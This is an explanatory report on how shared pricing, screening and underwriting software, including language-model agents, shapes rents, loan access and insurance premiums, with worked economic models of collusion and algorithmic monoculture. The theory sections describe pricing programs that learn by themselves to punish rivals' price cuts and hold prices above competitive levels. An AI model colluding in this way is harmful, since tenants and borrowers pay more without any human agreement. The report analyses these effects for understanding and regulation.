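# How many AI systems making similar decisions affect access to housing, credit and insurance

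## How software decides rents, loans and insurance premiums

In algorithmic pricing, software sets or recommends prices in response to data on demand, supply or rivals. Landlords use it for rents, and insurers use related methods for premiums. Other programs help firms choose whom to accept. Tenant screening companies score or report on people who apply for flats. Lenders and insurers use automated underwriting, in which software decides or recommends whether to grant a loan or a policy, and on what terms. Many firms in one market buy these programs from the same vendors, feed them the same records or build them in similar ways. The rent a household pays, or its chance of finding any landlord who will accept it, can therefore depend on the combined effect of all the programs in a market. Most of the research and litigation concerns the United States.

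The programs differ in how much they leave to people. A scoring model only turns a file about a person or a building into a number, such as a probability of default. Recommendation software proposes an action, such as charging $1,840 in rent for a particular flat from 1 March, and a member of staff accepts or changes it. An AI agent carries out a task in several steps by itself, reading messages or documents, using other programs and acting on the results. Most agents now on sale run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, while scoring and recommendation software mostly relies on older statistical methods.

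### One household, four decisions

The rent advertised online for a flat may come from revenue management software, which is algorithmic pricing for businesses with fixed capacity, such as apartment buildings and hotels. Yardi's *How Revenue IQ Apartment Unit Pricing Works* (2024) lists four inputs to the company's program: the number of flats available in the building, interest from prospective renters, the number of new leases, and the publicly advertised rents of comparable flats in the area. If most of these trends point the same way, the program recommends raising or lowering the rent. Otherwise it recommends no change. The size of a change depends on the landlord's goals, such as a target occupancy level. By Yardi's count, 17% of recommendations over five years were for increases, 11% were for decreases and 72% were for no change. The program also varies the price by move-in date and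 lease length, so a renter may see a lower rent for a longer lease.

Landlords can reject the rent that pricing software recommends. According to *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), the Department of Justice's complaint against the largest vendor of such software, a property manager each morning accepts the recommended rent, keeps the previous day's or overrides it, unless the landlord has turned on a setting that accepts changes automatically within limits. Some places restrict the data the software may use. ApartmentIQ's *Daylight*, another rent-pricing tool, has a configuration for jurisdictions such as Seattle and New York that uses only the building's own records.

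When the couple apply for the flat, the landlord may order a screening report. According to GAO's *Rental Housing* (2025), a review by the audit agency of the US Congress, screening tools take in credit and criminal history, proof of employment and income, and records of rent payments or evictions. They put out a report, sometimes with a score or a recommendation. The owner makes the decision, but may have little to check it against: advocacy groups told GAO that a tool can present a recommendation without the data behind it or the weight of each item. Errors do get in. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received about 26,700 complaints related to screening between January 2019 and September 2022, and about 17,200 of them concerned inaccurate information. (That is no measure of the error rate, since people with accurate reports seldom complain.)

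The mortgage lender enters the couple's income, debts and credit record into an automated underwriting system. In the United States, the system usually belongs to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. According to GAO's *Property Technology for Homebuying* (2025), the system evaluates the credit risk and reports whether the loan qualifies for sale to the company. A separate program, an automated valuation model, estimates the house's value from past sales and the property's features, although lenders still order a traditional appraisal for most purchases.

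Lenders make the credit decision, not Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. A lender may approve a loan that fails the two companies' test, but it must then keep the loan or find another buyer. This is practical for a bank that holds loans on its own books, but expensive for non-bank lenders, which sell most of their mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

Finally, the couple ask for a quote on home insurance. An insurer typically uses the address, the age and construction of the house, the condition of the roof, the cost of rebuilding, past claims and, in most US states, a score that a vendor calculates from credit records. The software then returns a decision on whether to offer a policy, and a premium. Insurers usually calculate the premium from a rating plan, which multiplies a base amount by a factor for each characteristic. With a base of $1,000, a factor of 1.3 for an old roof and a factor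 of 0.9 for a clean claims history, the couple would pay $1,170. State regulators oversee these plans, and an insurer must generally charge the premium its filed plan produces. An employee can correct the facts, send an inspector or decline the house, but cannot negotiate the premium as a landlord can negotiate rent.

### The price effect and the access effect

When many such systems are in use at once, they can move prices together, so that households pay more although each firm sets its own price. This is the price effect. They can also refuse the same people, which is the access effect. Either effect can occur without the other. A pricing program can raise rents across a district without turning anyone down. A family can also be shut out of every building in the district because the landlords use the same screening score, even if no one's rent rises. In insurance the two effects overlap,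 because a high enough premium works as a refusal.

The price effect needs some vocabulary from economics. A markup is the gap between a price and the cost of supplying one more unit, which economists often express as a share of the price. Elasticity of demand measures how strongly buyers react to a price: with an elasticity of 5, a rise of 1% costs a seller about 5% of its sales. (Economists write the number with a minus sign, which the formula below drops.) For a firm that maximises only its own profit, a textbook rule ties the two together:

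(price − cost) / price = 1 / elasticity

Suppose that a flat costs $1,000 a month to supply, and that a landlord who raises the rent alone faces an elasticity of 5, because tenants can move next door. The rule gives a markup of 20% and a rent of $1,250. Now let every landlord in town raise rents in step. Moving next door no longer helps, and tenants can escape only by leaving town, sharing or going back to their parents. The elasticity that matters to the landlords as a group is lower, say 2.5, and the rule then gives a markup of 40% and a rent of about $1,667. (The example ignores the fixed number of flats, which a serious model of rents has to include.)

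A supracompetitive price is one above the price that firms would charge if each maximised only its own profit. In this town, that means any rent over $1,250. Landlords could reach such a rent through a cartel, which is illegal, or through tacit coordination, in which firms keep prices above the competitive level without communicating or agreeing. Yardi's fourth input is one way separate programs might affect each other, since a higher advertised rent in one building becomes a reason for a higher rent in the next. But rents can also rise together under ordinary competition, for example when a large employer moves to town. A shared rise is therefore weak evidence of coordination by itself, and the hard question is whether rents are higher than they would be if each landlord set them independently.

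A single source of estimates can also influence many sellers who never deal with each other. One study in GAO's review of homebuying found that higher valuations from the property website Zillow led to higher listing prices in several US cities, and higher valuations after listing generally led to higher sale prices. Representatives of an online platform responded that traditional appraisals and tax assessments carry similar risks.

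*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) uses "algorithmic monoculture" for a situation in which several decision-makers who control access to valued goods rely on the same or similar datasets or models. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a field of identical plants. In a rental market, the equivalent is a mistake or a harsh rule that every landlord applies to the same applicant.

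Suppose three landlords each refuse 20% of applicants. If their decisions were statistically independent, all three would refuse 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of applicants. If all three followed the same score with the same cut-off, they would all refuse the same 20%. Real landlords' decisions would never be fully independent, even with no software in common, because most of them care about income and past arrears. The share refused by all three in a real market should therefore be above 0.8%, but shared software would explain only part of the excess.

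An inspector who visits one of these landlords finds a refusal rate of 20% in either case. The error rate and the gap between racial groups can also be identical. The two cases differ in whether the people this landlord turns away can find a flat elsewhere, and the landlord's files hold no information about that. Jain and colleagues cite a growing number of scholars who criticise fairness tests for evaluating each decision separately when people encounter such systems repeatedly.

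A check of one landlord's prices fails in a similar way. The inspector may find a program that reads public advertisements, a manager who can override it and a rent that is reasonable given what neighbouring landlords charge. All of this can be true whether the rent is $1,250 or $1,667, because the inspector takes the neighbours' rents as given. A firm can therefore be individually compliant, meaning that its own conduct, examined alone, breaks no rule, while the market as a whole produces either effect.

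### Why necessities differ from other goods

Households cannot put off renting a home as they might put off buying a television, because they need somewhere to live when their lease ends. The Department of Justice builds part of its case on this point and argues that demand for flats is relatively inelastic, meaning that a change in rent produces only a small change in the number of renters. Its complaint notes that Americans without a college degree spent 30% of their income on rent in 2000 and 42% in 2017, and that by 2022 about 12.1 million households spent more than half of theirs. These figures are consistent with inelastic demand but don't prove it, since weak wage growth would also push the share up. If the claim is right, it matters a good deal for the price effect, because where the elasticity for a whole market is below 1, landlords who acted as one would take in more money from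 every increase until rents were high enough that tenants began to leave.

One refusal can also cause another. Jain and colleagues borrow the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a decision point that people must pass through to reach other opportunities. Bottlenecks often form chains, in which the result of one decision becomes an input to the next. For example, mortgage lenders require insurance on the house. Fannie Mae also sets insurance requirements, and its *Servicing Policy Communications* list an update to them in March 2026. If every insurer declines a house with an old roof in a wildfire zone, the buyers lose the mortgage even though the lender had no objection to them.

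They then go back to renting. If they cannot afford a rent increase, their landlord may file an eviction case, which may appear in their screening reports and lead other landlords to refuse them. High prices in one market can therefore lead to refusals in another, and a study of rents alone or of screening alone would miss part of the harm.

### What AI agents do in these markets in 2026

Language-model agents have spread quickly through the rental business, but the product lists from RealPage and Yardi include none for setting rents. RealPage's *Meet the AI Workforce* presents seven agents, all running on OpenAI models, for jobs such as leasing, repairs, accounts and purchasing. The leasing agent answers questions about prices and availability, so renters may well learn a flat's price from a language model. In August 2026 RealPage (2026) reported that more than 175 management companies used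 the leasing agent, and announced a principle that a person is always accountable for the decisions AI supports. In June, Yardi (2026) listed agents for leasing, resident services, maintenance and accounting.

The absence of a pricing agent from a sales brochure is only modest evidence that none exists, because a vendor that the government has sued over rent-setting has little reason to advertise one. RealPage has also opened its platform to outside AI models, starting with a connection to OpenAI, and a landlord could presumably ask such a model for advice on rents without buying a pricing agent. Older software without a language model can also change rents without human review when its recommendations are accepted automatically.

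In mortgages, AI agents have come closer to making the decision. TD, a large Canadian bank, launched a mortgage agent in May 2026. It classifies the applicant's documents, calculates income, checks the file against bank policy, flags discrepancies and writes a summary memo for the underwriter, according to PYMNTS's *Mortgage Underwriters Get an AI Agent Assist*. It also gathers missing documents, as Crosman (2026) reported in *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions*. An employee still makes the final decision, according to iPhone in Canada's *TD Bank Just Cut Mortgage Paperwork From 15 Hours to 3 Minutes* (2026), but the agent influences it because the underwriter starts from the agent's calculation of income and list of problems.

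PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026) reported in July that AI agents now handle credit scoring and risk assessment autonomously. Its main example is an agent from the vendor Tavant, which produces a pre-approval letter for a named buyer and amount after one prompt from an estate agent. This is a step towards AI agents making loans, but a pre-approval is not a final loan, and the example does not show what kind of model checks the buyer's finances. The article also cites a survey of more than 150 mortgage professionals, over half of whom expected AI underwriting and credit score analysis to change their business more than any other technology on offer this year. The survey did not measure how many loans such systems decide.

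However, GAO found in September 2025 that lenders did not widely use AI to make credit decisions on mortgages. Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's systems did not use AI to decide which loans qualify for purchase, although machine learning supplied some of the inputs, including property values at Fannie Mae and summaries of credit information at Freddie Mac. The finding predates the launches of 2026, and there has been no similarly broad count since. The two companies may provide better figures. Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) applies to every lender that sells it home loans. National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae AI Governance Deadline Arrives Aug. 6* explains that under these rules, lenders are responsible for the AI in their vendors' products, and Fannie Mae may ask them which kinds of AI they use and for what purpose.

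The GAO reviews and these announcements don't show how far AI agents have advanced in home insurance. An agent could collect the facts about a house, issue the quote and perhaps recommend that the insurer refuse coverage, but where the insurer must charge its filed rate, the premium would still come from the rating plan's table of factors.

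## Theory: how separate pricing systems can raise prices

The markup rule shows how much landlords could gain by raising rents together, but not how they would come to do so. Economists have described four ways pricing software could lead them to do it: a common vendor that sets prices for its clients as a group, pooled private data, programs that learn to punish price cuts, and rules that react quickly or automatically to rivals' prices. Not all of these require an agreement. An example with two landlords can illustrate each one.

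### The independent rent and the joint rent

Suppose two landlords own similar buildings. The number of flats each can let, q, depends on both rents, p:

q1 = 100 − 2p1 + p2

q2 = 100 − 2p2 + p1

The units are arbitrary, and the landlords have no costs, so profit is the rent times the number of flats let. If landlord 1 raises the rent by 1, two tenants leave, and one of them moves into landlord 2's building.

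Landlord 1's profit is p1 × (100 − 2p1 + p2). For a given p2 it peaks where its slope, 100 − 4p1 + p2, equals zero. This gives landlord 1's best response:

p1 = (100 + p2) / 4

Landlord 2's best response follows the same formula, with the two rents swapped. Both rents are best responses only when the landlords charge the same rent p and p = (100 + p) / 4, so each charges 33.3, lets 66.7 flats and earns 2,222. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, because neither landlord can earn more by changing only their own rent.

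Now suppose that the two always charge the same rent. Each lets 100 − p flats and earns p × (100 − p), which peaks at a rent of 50. Each landlord then lets only 50 flats but earns 2,500. (Whether the owner of a nearly full building would really leave flats empty is a question for the statistical studies of rents.)

A rent of 50 is not stable by itself, though. If landlord 2 charges 50, landlord 1's best response is 37.5, which brings in 75 tenants and a profit of 2,812.5. Landlord 2 keeps only 37.5 tenants and earns 1,875. Each landlord can gain 312.5 by undercutting, as long as the other does not react.

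### A common vendor

The most direct route is a vendor whose program sets its clients' rents to maximise their profit as a group. Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, works out what happens when only part of a market uses such a program. His market has many firms instead of two, but the demand formula is the same, with the average rent of the other buildings in place of p2. Let θ be the penetration of the software, meaning the share of the local market that uses it. If the adopters (the landlords who use it) have agreed to do so together, the example's numbers give these average rents:

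adopters: 400 / (12 − 3θ − θ²)

non-adopters: (400 − 100θ) / (12 − 3θ − θ²)

| Penetration | Adopters' average rent | Non-adopters' average rent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 33.3 |
| 25% | 35.8 | 33.5 |
| 50% | 39.0 | 34.1 |
| 75% | 43.5 | 35.4 |
| 100% | 50.0 | – |

Non-adopters also raise their rents, even though they have agreed to nothing, because prices in this market are strategic complements, meaning that when one firm raises its price, the best price for its rivals also goes up. Under the best-response formula, landlord 1 does best to add 1 to its rent for every 4 that landlord 2 adds. Non-adopters charge less than adopters and win tenants from them, but their tenants still pay more than 33.3. A study that used non-adopters' rents as the competitive level would therefore underestimate how much the software raises rents.

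All this depends on the agreement. Suppose instead that each landlord decides alone whether to subscribe, and that the vendor charges a fixed fee. The fee can then be no more than a landlord gains by subscribing rather than staying out while the others subscribe. If the program set rents of 50, a subscriber would earn 2,500, while a landlord who stayed out and charged 37.5 would earn 2,812.5, so nobody would pay for the program. Smaller markups also reduce what a landlord would pay, for the same reason. When all the other landlords subscribe, an average rent of 33.3 + m reduces it by 9m²/8. Harrington finds that the vendor earns most by leaving the average rent at 33.3, whatever share of landlords subscribes.

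In this model, the vendor sells better tracking of demand. Suppose the 100 in the demand formula becomes 80 in a weak month and 120 in a strong one, and every landlord uses software that can tell the two apart. If each landlord had designed their own software, they would charge 26.7 in the weak month and 40 in the strong one. The vendor's program charges 23.3 and 43.3. The average rent is the same, but the vendor's program charges more when more people are looking for a flat. Harrington (2022), in *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, uses a two-firm version to show that this greater variability harms consumers and raises the industry's profit, even though the average price does not change.

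*The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington and Ortner, 2025) adds two assumptions, that landlords can override the program and that the vendor can cut off any client who ignores its recommendations. The threat of being cut off makes clients comply, but the vendor still does best without a markup on average.

The zero-markup result depends on an assumption about fees. In the 2022 paper, Harrington excludes fees tied to clients' profits because a vendor paid that way could act as a cartel manager. But in *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, he accepts that a vendor may have an incentive to recommend supracompetitive prices without its clients' support or knowledge. He has disclosed that a defendant in litigation over hotel pricing software retained him after he had begun the 2024 study, and that no client reviewed the paper.

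Landlords can reach an agreement without meeting. In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, competitors (the spokes) agree through a common third party (the hub). A vendor could create one by promising to supply its pricing program only if enough rivals also buy it or, more subtly, by lowering the fee as more of them sign up. Harrington (2026), in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, argues that such a vendor is an unusually effective hub because it receives its clients' actual prices and can see at once which of them has broken the agreement.

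Harrington's test for an agreement follows from the table. Adopters' average rent should rise with penetration and exceed that of non-adopters if landlords agreed to adopt, but should do neither if they adopted independently. However, landlords in booming districts may buy the software sooner, in which case rents and penetration would rise together without coordination. A vendor that chose on its own to maximize its clients' joint profit would also produce the same pattern as an agreement, so the test detects joint pricing more reliably than it detects an agreement.

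Splitting the market among several vendors may not solve the problem either. *The Role of Secondary Algorithmic Tacit Collusion in Achieving Market Alignment* argues that prices can align across several vendors, even in markets with many sellers. It disputes the common assumption that competition among vendors keeps their clients competing.

### Pooled private data

A vendor can also change what each landlord knows, without trying to maximise their joint profit. In this example, the weak and strong levels of demand are the same as before, but each building's demand varies independently of the other's. A landlord who knows only their own building's demand charges 28.3 in a weak month and 38.3 in a strong one, whatever the demand next door.

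Now suppose that the software draws on both landlords' private records, while each landlord still maximises only its own profit. Landlord 1's rent becomes (4a1 + a2) / 15, where a1 and a2 are the demand levels of landlords 1 and 2. When landlord 1's demand is strong, its rent is 40 if landlord 2's demand is also strong and 37.3 if landlord 2's is weak. When landlord 1's demand is weak, its rent is 29.3 if landlord 2's demand is strong and 26.7 if both are weak. The two landlords' rents now move together, but their average is still 33.3.

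Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal, in *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing*, reach a similar result in a fuller model. Sharing information makes each seller's price more sensitive to its own demand and to its rivals' demand, and makes prices more correlated across sellers. Both effects are stronger when a common vendor designs the pricing program than when sellers design their own.

Correlated quotes can hurt customers even if the average quote stays the same. Suppose two sellers each estimate what a particular customer will pay and quote either 40 or 60, with equal chances. If their errors are independent, a customer who takes the lower quote pays 45 on average. If both use the same estimate, their quotes are identical and the customer pays 50 on average. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) models competition between firms that set a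 separate price for each customer, and finds that higher correlation lowers consumer welfare. It also finds that as customers become more sensitive to price, firms have a growing incentive to accept less accurate predictions in exchange for coordination. These findings matter more for loans, where lenders often quote individual rates, than for flats with one advertised rent.

This route requires the software to use rivals' unpublished information, but it does not require the firms to agree on prices. They might agree to exchange information, which can itself be unlawful. Harrington argues, however, that giving private data to a vendor is weak evidence of such an agreement, because a firm may benefit from the vendor's skill with the data even if none of its rivals signs up.

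The telltale sign would be a rent change in response to something the landlord could not have seen. For example, a burst pipe might lead a dozen tenants in one building to give notice, and the rent next door might fall before the damaged building advertises any change. Software that reads only public listings could not have reacted so early. A local factory closure would not be useful evidence, because it directly affects demand for both buildings.

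### Programs that learn to punish price cuts

The temptation to undercut disappears if the rival's reaction costs enough. Suppose that each landlord's program charges 50 as long as both charged 50 last month, and that after any cut both charge 33.3 for a while before returning to 50. A landlord who cuts gains 312.5 at once and then loses 277.8 (2,500 less 2,222) in each month of punishment. Let δ be the value today of one dollar of profit next month, so that a patient firm has a δ close to 1. Cutting does not pay if

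277.8 × (δ + δ² + …) ≥ 312.5

with one term in the brackets for each month of punishment. One month is too short however patient the landlords are, since 277.8 is less than 312.5. Two months are enough if δ is at least 0.67, and a punishment that never ends is enough if δ is at least 0.53.

Several simulations have shown that learning algorithms can find such strategies without instructions to collude. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) used a program that had learned by trial and error against other programs. It charges the monopoly price until a rival undercuts it, then charges a low price until both firms have done so for one period, and then returns to the monopoly price. Two firms at the monopoly price earn 120 each. Because all customers go to the cheapest seller, a firm that undercuts earns 180, but it earns only 30 in the punishment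 period. With these profits, a single period of punishment is enough to deter undercutting if δ is at least 2/3.

Pricing programs can raise prices this way without an agreement or a common vendor. They must observe rivals' prices, remember at least the last period and give weight to future profit. Their owners must also let them run without interfering, which may be the hardest condition to meet. When Normann and colleagues let people choose whether to use the program, prices in the last of five games were lower than in markets without it, partly because participants overrode it or undercut it. A landlord who reviews recommended rents every morning can do the same.

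Punishment shows in the timing of prices. If a landlord cuts the rent and then restores it, an ordinary competitor has no reason to keep its own rent low, because its best response depends on the landlord's current rent. A program that punishes price cuts keeps its rent low for a time after the cut has ended, then raises it again with no change in demand.

### Why better forecasts can lower prices

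*Collusion by Algorithm* (Miklós-Thal and Tucker, 2019) shows that better predictions of demand, a main selling point of pricing software, can make it harder for firms to collude. In the paper's model, sellers keep prices high because coordination would break down if one of them cut its price. Better forecasts let sellers fit the collusive price to demand, which raises their profit, but also let each seller see when a cut would be most profitable.

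In the example of the two landlords, suppose demand for both buildings is equally likely to be 80 in a weak month or 120 in a strong one, and any rent cut ends cooperation for good. Landlords who cannot forecast demand charge 50 every month, and each can expect to gain 312.5 by undercutting. With perfect forecasts, the joint rent is 60 in strong months and 40 in weak ones, and undercutting gains 450 in a strong month and 200 in a weak one.

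The loss from a breakdown hardly changes, rising from 277.8 a month without forecasts to 288.9 with them. As a result, the δ needed to sustain the joint rent in strong months rises from 0.53 to 0.61. Landlords whose patience lies between these values can collude fully with poor forecasts but not with good ones. To keep cooperating, they would have to set their rent below 60 in strong months.

This is a serious objection to the claim that more data and better software always favour coordination, but it applies to firms that can see each other's price cuts. Martin and Rasch (2022) study secret price cuts and find that as firms get better at predicting demand, profit first falls and then rises. Good forecasts presumably help a firm tell a rival's secret price cut from a month of weak demand.

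Harrington's work on cartels run by a vendor also reaches the opposite result from Miklós-Thal and Tucker's. The vendor can sustain a higher markup when demand varies more. The results differ because a landlord who leaves the vendor to undercut the others also loses the ability to track demand, which makes leaving less attractive. In Miklós-Thal and Tucker's model, a seller that undercuts its rivals still has its own prediction of demand.

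In *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Miklós-Thal and Tucker (2024) warn against programs whose main input is competitors' prices. If forecasting undermines coordination, markups should be lowest when sellers can predict strong demand, whereas landlords in ordinary competition would raise their markups at such times.

### Fast or committed pricing rules

In the fourth route a firm does nothing that looks like collusion. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, start from the fact that some firms can change prices much more often than others. Suppose landlord 1 sets the rent once a month, while landlord 2 has software that reacts within minutes and always charges its best response, (100 + p1) / 4. Landlord 1 knows that any cut will bring a cut next door before many renters have seen it. Its profit is no longer p1 × (100 − 2p1 + p2) with p2 fixed, but

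p1 × (100 − 2p1 + (100 + p1) / 4) = p1 × (125 − 1.75p1)

This peaks at a rent of 35.7, and landlord 2 responds with 33.9. Both landlords earn more than 2,222, and landlord 2, the faster one, gains more (2,302 against 2,232). The rise is small because only half of the tenants who leave one building move to the other. In Brown and MacKay's example, where every lost customer goes to the rival, the slow firm's price rises by 50% and the fast firm's by 25%.

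Speed alone has no effect if both landlords are equally fast, because neither can then count on the other to follow, but committing to a pricing rule can still raise rents. Suppose each landlord's program charges 20 plus half of the other's rent, and neither landlord changes the rule in the short run. The two rules meet at a rent of 40, where each landlord earns 2,400. If landlord 1 abandons the rule and sets a rent p1 by hand, its profit is p1 × (120 − 1.5p1), which also peaks at 40. Landlord 1 therefore gains nothing by undercutting, even though neither rule uses past prices or includes a punishment.

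Steeper rules bring the rents closer to 50. A rule that adds a fraction s of the rival's rent to a suitable fixed amount supports a rent of 100 / (3 − s), which is 47.6 when s is 0.9. When s is 1, the programs match each other's rents, and any pair of equal rents satisfies both rules. Brown and MacKay therefore don't count mutual price matching as a solution. In their example, where customers can also buy nothing, a much flatter rule reaches the price that maximizes joint profit.

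The theory's weakness is that almost any pair of prices, including low ones, can result from some pair of simple rules. Brown and MacKay expect high prices because firms have reason to follow rivals' price increases as well as their cuts. In their simulations of firms that experiment with rules, prices mostly end above the competitive level. Miklós-Thal and Tucker also describe a small experiment in which business students competed in markets of three sellers over two weeks. Prices were closer to the joint-profit level in markets where the students could use rules such as "match the lowest price" than in markets where they could not, and this difference grew in the second week.

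A single firm may be able to raise prices on its own. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, show that a fast firm which commits to a pricing rule for several periods can raise prices even against a short-sighted rival that could not sustain collusion, and can earn more than it would under full collusion. In an extreme example, landlord 2's program charges 45 if landlord 1 charges 60, and otherwise sets the rent to zero. Landlord 1 earns 1,500 by charging 60 and at most 1,250 by charging anything else, so it charges 60 and landlord 2 earns 3,150.

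None of this requires an agreement between sellers. The software must track rivals' prices and react before most customers have chosen, and the rivals must believe that its owner will not override it. MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, point out that the result can look like healthy competition. A shopper who finds the same allergy tablets at $17, $14 and $13 will take the cheapest and feel that the search was worthwhile, although all three prices may be above the competitive level.

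When firms change prices at different speeds, the faster firm charges less and quickly follows the slower one's changes. Brown and MacKay found this pattern among five online sellers of allergy drugs. Compared with the fastest seller, one that changed prices daily charged about 10% more for the same products, and two that changed them weekly charged about 30% more. In their calibrated model, the differences in pricing technology raise average prices by 5%. A vendor's cartel would be expected to produce the reverse pattern, with users of the software charging more than non-users. The pattern is not conclusive evidence that speed causes the price differences, since the slower sellers may also have less price-sensitive customers.

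When both firms use committed rules, the evidence is in the slope of each rule, meaning how much a firm raises its price for a given increase in its rival's price. Two landlords competing in the ordinary way would each raise their rent by a quarter of any increase in the other's rent, while the programs that hold rents at 40 raise them by half. An investigator who found a slope of one half in a real program would still need to estimate demand before calling it excessive, because one half could be the competitive response in another market.

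## Theory: what changes when many firms screen people with the same model

Suppose 100,000 people each apply to the same five lenders, and every lender refuses 20% of them. If the lenders decided independently, all five would refuse 32 people (0.2⁵, or 0.032%), compared with 20,000 if they used the same score and cut-off.

| Refusals per applicant | Applicants, independent decisions | Applicants, identical decisions |
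|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,768 | 80,000 |
| 1 | 40,960 | 0 |
| 2 | 20,480 | 0 |
| 3 | 5,120 | 0 |
| 4 | 640 | 0 |
| 5 | 32 | 20,000 |

The lenders issue 100,000 refusals in either case, so the shared score only changes how those refusals are distributed among applicants. It also helps many people, since 80,000 applicants now get five offers. But a household needs only one loan, so a fifth offer is worth much less to it than a first.

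### Measuring systemic rejection

Systemic rejection is the refusal of one person by every decision-maker to whom that person applies. The independence baseline is the rate of systemic rejection to expect if the firms' decisions were statistically independent, which is the product of their refusal rates. Outcome homogenization is the excess of the observed rate over this baseline. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, express it as a ratio:

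H = observed rate of systemic rejection / (r1 × r2 × … × rk)

Here r1 to rk are the refusal rates of the k firms. An H of 1 means the observed rate equals the baseline, and a higher H means refusals fall on the same people more often than they would if the firms' decisions were independent. For the five lenders that share one score, H is 0.2 / 0.00032, or 625.

The ratio is awkward to compare across markets because it depends on the number of lenders and their refusal rates. Two lenders with identical decisions and a refusal rate of 20% have an H of 5, although they shut out the same share of people as the five do. Two identical lenders that refuse half of all applicants have an H of 2. Bommasani and colleagues chose a ratio so that a low overall failure rate would not hide the few people whom every model fails. It does that well, but finding out how many people are shut out also requires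 the overall failure rate.

A harder problem is that the baseline treats all applicants as alike. Suppose that half of the applicants have weak credit and each lender refuses 38% of them, while the other half have strong credit and each lender refuses 2%. The overall refusal rate is still 20%. If the five lenders share no software and decide independently within each half, about 0.4% of applicants will be refused by all five, and H will be about 12. A high H therefore doesn't prove that lenders share software or that any of them made a mistake. In this example, an investigator could find that the difference in credit explains the high H by calculating H separately for each half, where it equals 1.

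Some people should be refused everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of would-be lawyers who have not passed the bar exam. Their formula also works if the investigator counts wrong decisions instead of refusals, which would separate applicants refused by mistake from those who are poor credit risks. This is difficult for loans because a lender seldom learns whether someone it refused would have repaid.

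H can rise even when firms buy different programs. Bommasani and colleagues propose a "component-sharing hypothesis", which predicts that models built from the same training data or the same underlying model will fail the same people more often. Their experiments gave it mixed support.

### Why a more accurate shared model can lead to worse choices

Accuracy is the obvious reason to use a shared model, but it does not guarantee better decisions overall. Even if a vendor's score makes fewer mistakes than each firm's own staff, firms that all use it do not necessarily make better choices as a group. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for hiring, and the argument also applies to flats.

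Suppose two landlords each have one vacant flat, and the same three people apply to both. To either landlord, Ann is worth 10 as a tenant, Ben 6 and Cal 2. The landlords choose in random order, and the second picks from the two remaining applicants. A landlord who relies on personal judgement ranks the three correctly 80% of the time and ranks Ann last, behind Ben and then Cal, the other 20%. A vendor's score makes the same mistake only 6% of the time, but it gives both landlords the same ranking.

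If both landlords use their own judgement, Ann misses out only when both overlook her, which happens 4% of the time. If both use the score, she misses out whenever the score is wrong, which happens 6% of the time. The average total value of the two tenants is 15.68 with separate judgements and 15.52 with the score, even though the score is more accurate than either landlord's own judgement.

The landlords will buy the score anyway. These are one landlord's average results:

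| | Other landlord uses own judgement | Other landlord uses the score |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement | 7.84 | 7.67 |
| Score | 8.23 | 7.76 |

Each landlord does better by using the score, whatever the other does, so both use it and end up with 7.76 when they could have had 7.84. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

Their theorem shows that, however accurate the firms' own judgement is, there is some more accurate shared ranking that every firm will adopt and that leaves them all worse off, as long as two conditions hold. The first is that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. This makes a fresh opinion valuable, because a landlord who chooses second with the shared score can only take the next name on a list the first landlord has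 already used. The second condition is that a landlord who chooses second does better when the first landlord is less accurate, because a less accurate rival leaves better applicants behind.

The proof starts with a shared ranking that is no more accurate than private judgement. If a firm's rival uses this ranking, the firm does better by relying on its own judgement. As the ranking improves, the firm eventually reaches a point where it would earn the same either way. By the condition about careless rivals, it would earn more at that point if the rival gave the ranking up. In the example, a landlord reaches this point when the score's error rate falls to about 7.7%. Between 7.7% and 4%, both landlords use the score and are worse off for it, and only below 4% does using it make them better off.

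That is a narrow range, and the losses in it are usually small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, with three candidates, the total value is about 4% lower than with independent judgement. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets a value of 0.551 instead of 0.552. The conditions can also fail to hold. In one standard model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in a case with 15 candidates, a firm does better using its rival's ranking than an equally accurate one of its own.

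Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when every firm picks the source of advice that suits it best, the total value of the candidates they select is at least half of what the best possible choice of sources would give. (The 2021 paper is by Jon Kleinberg.) The result holds for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private sources.

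When no firm can gain by switching sources, the candidates firms get are together worth at least half as much as those they would get under the best choice of sources. If rivals have already taken at least half the value of those best-case candidates by the time each firm chooses, that value is already part of the actual total. Otherwise, more than half is still available to firms that switch to the source they would use under the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms must already be getting at least that much.

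The bound is tight, so no better guarantee is possible under the same assumptions. The bound holds only if each source is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. A source with a systematic bias may violate this condition, and the guarantee weakens as the violation grows, until there is no guarantee at all. The bound also counts only value to the firms. If a landlord takes Cal instead of Ann, the calculated loss is 8, however much Ann is harmed by being without a home.

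### Fixed numbers of flats, movable numbers of loans

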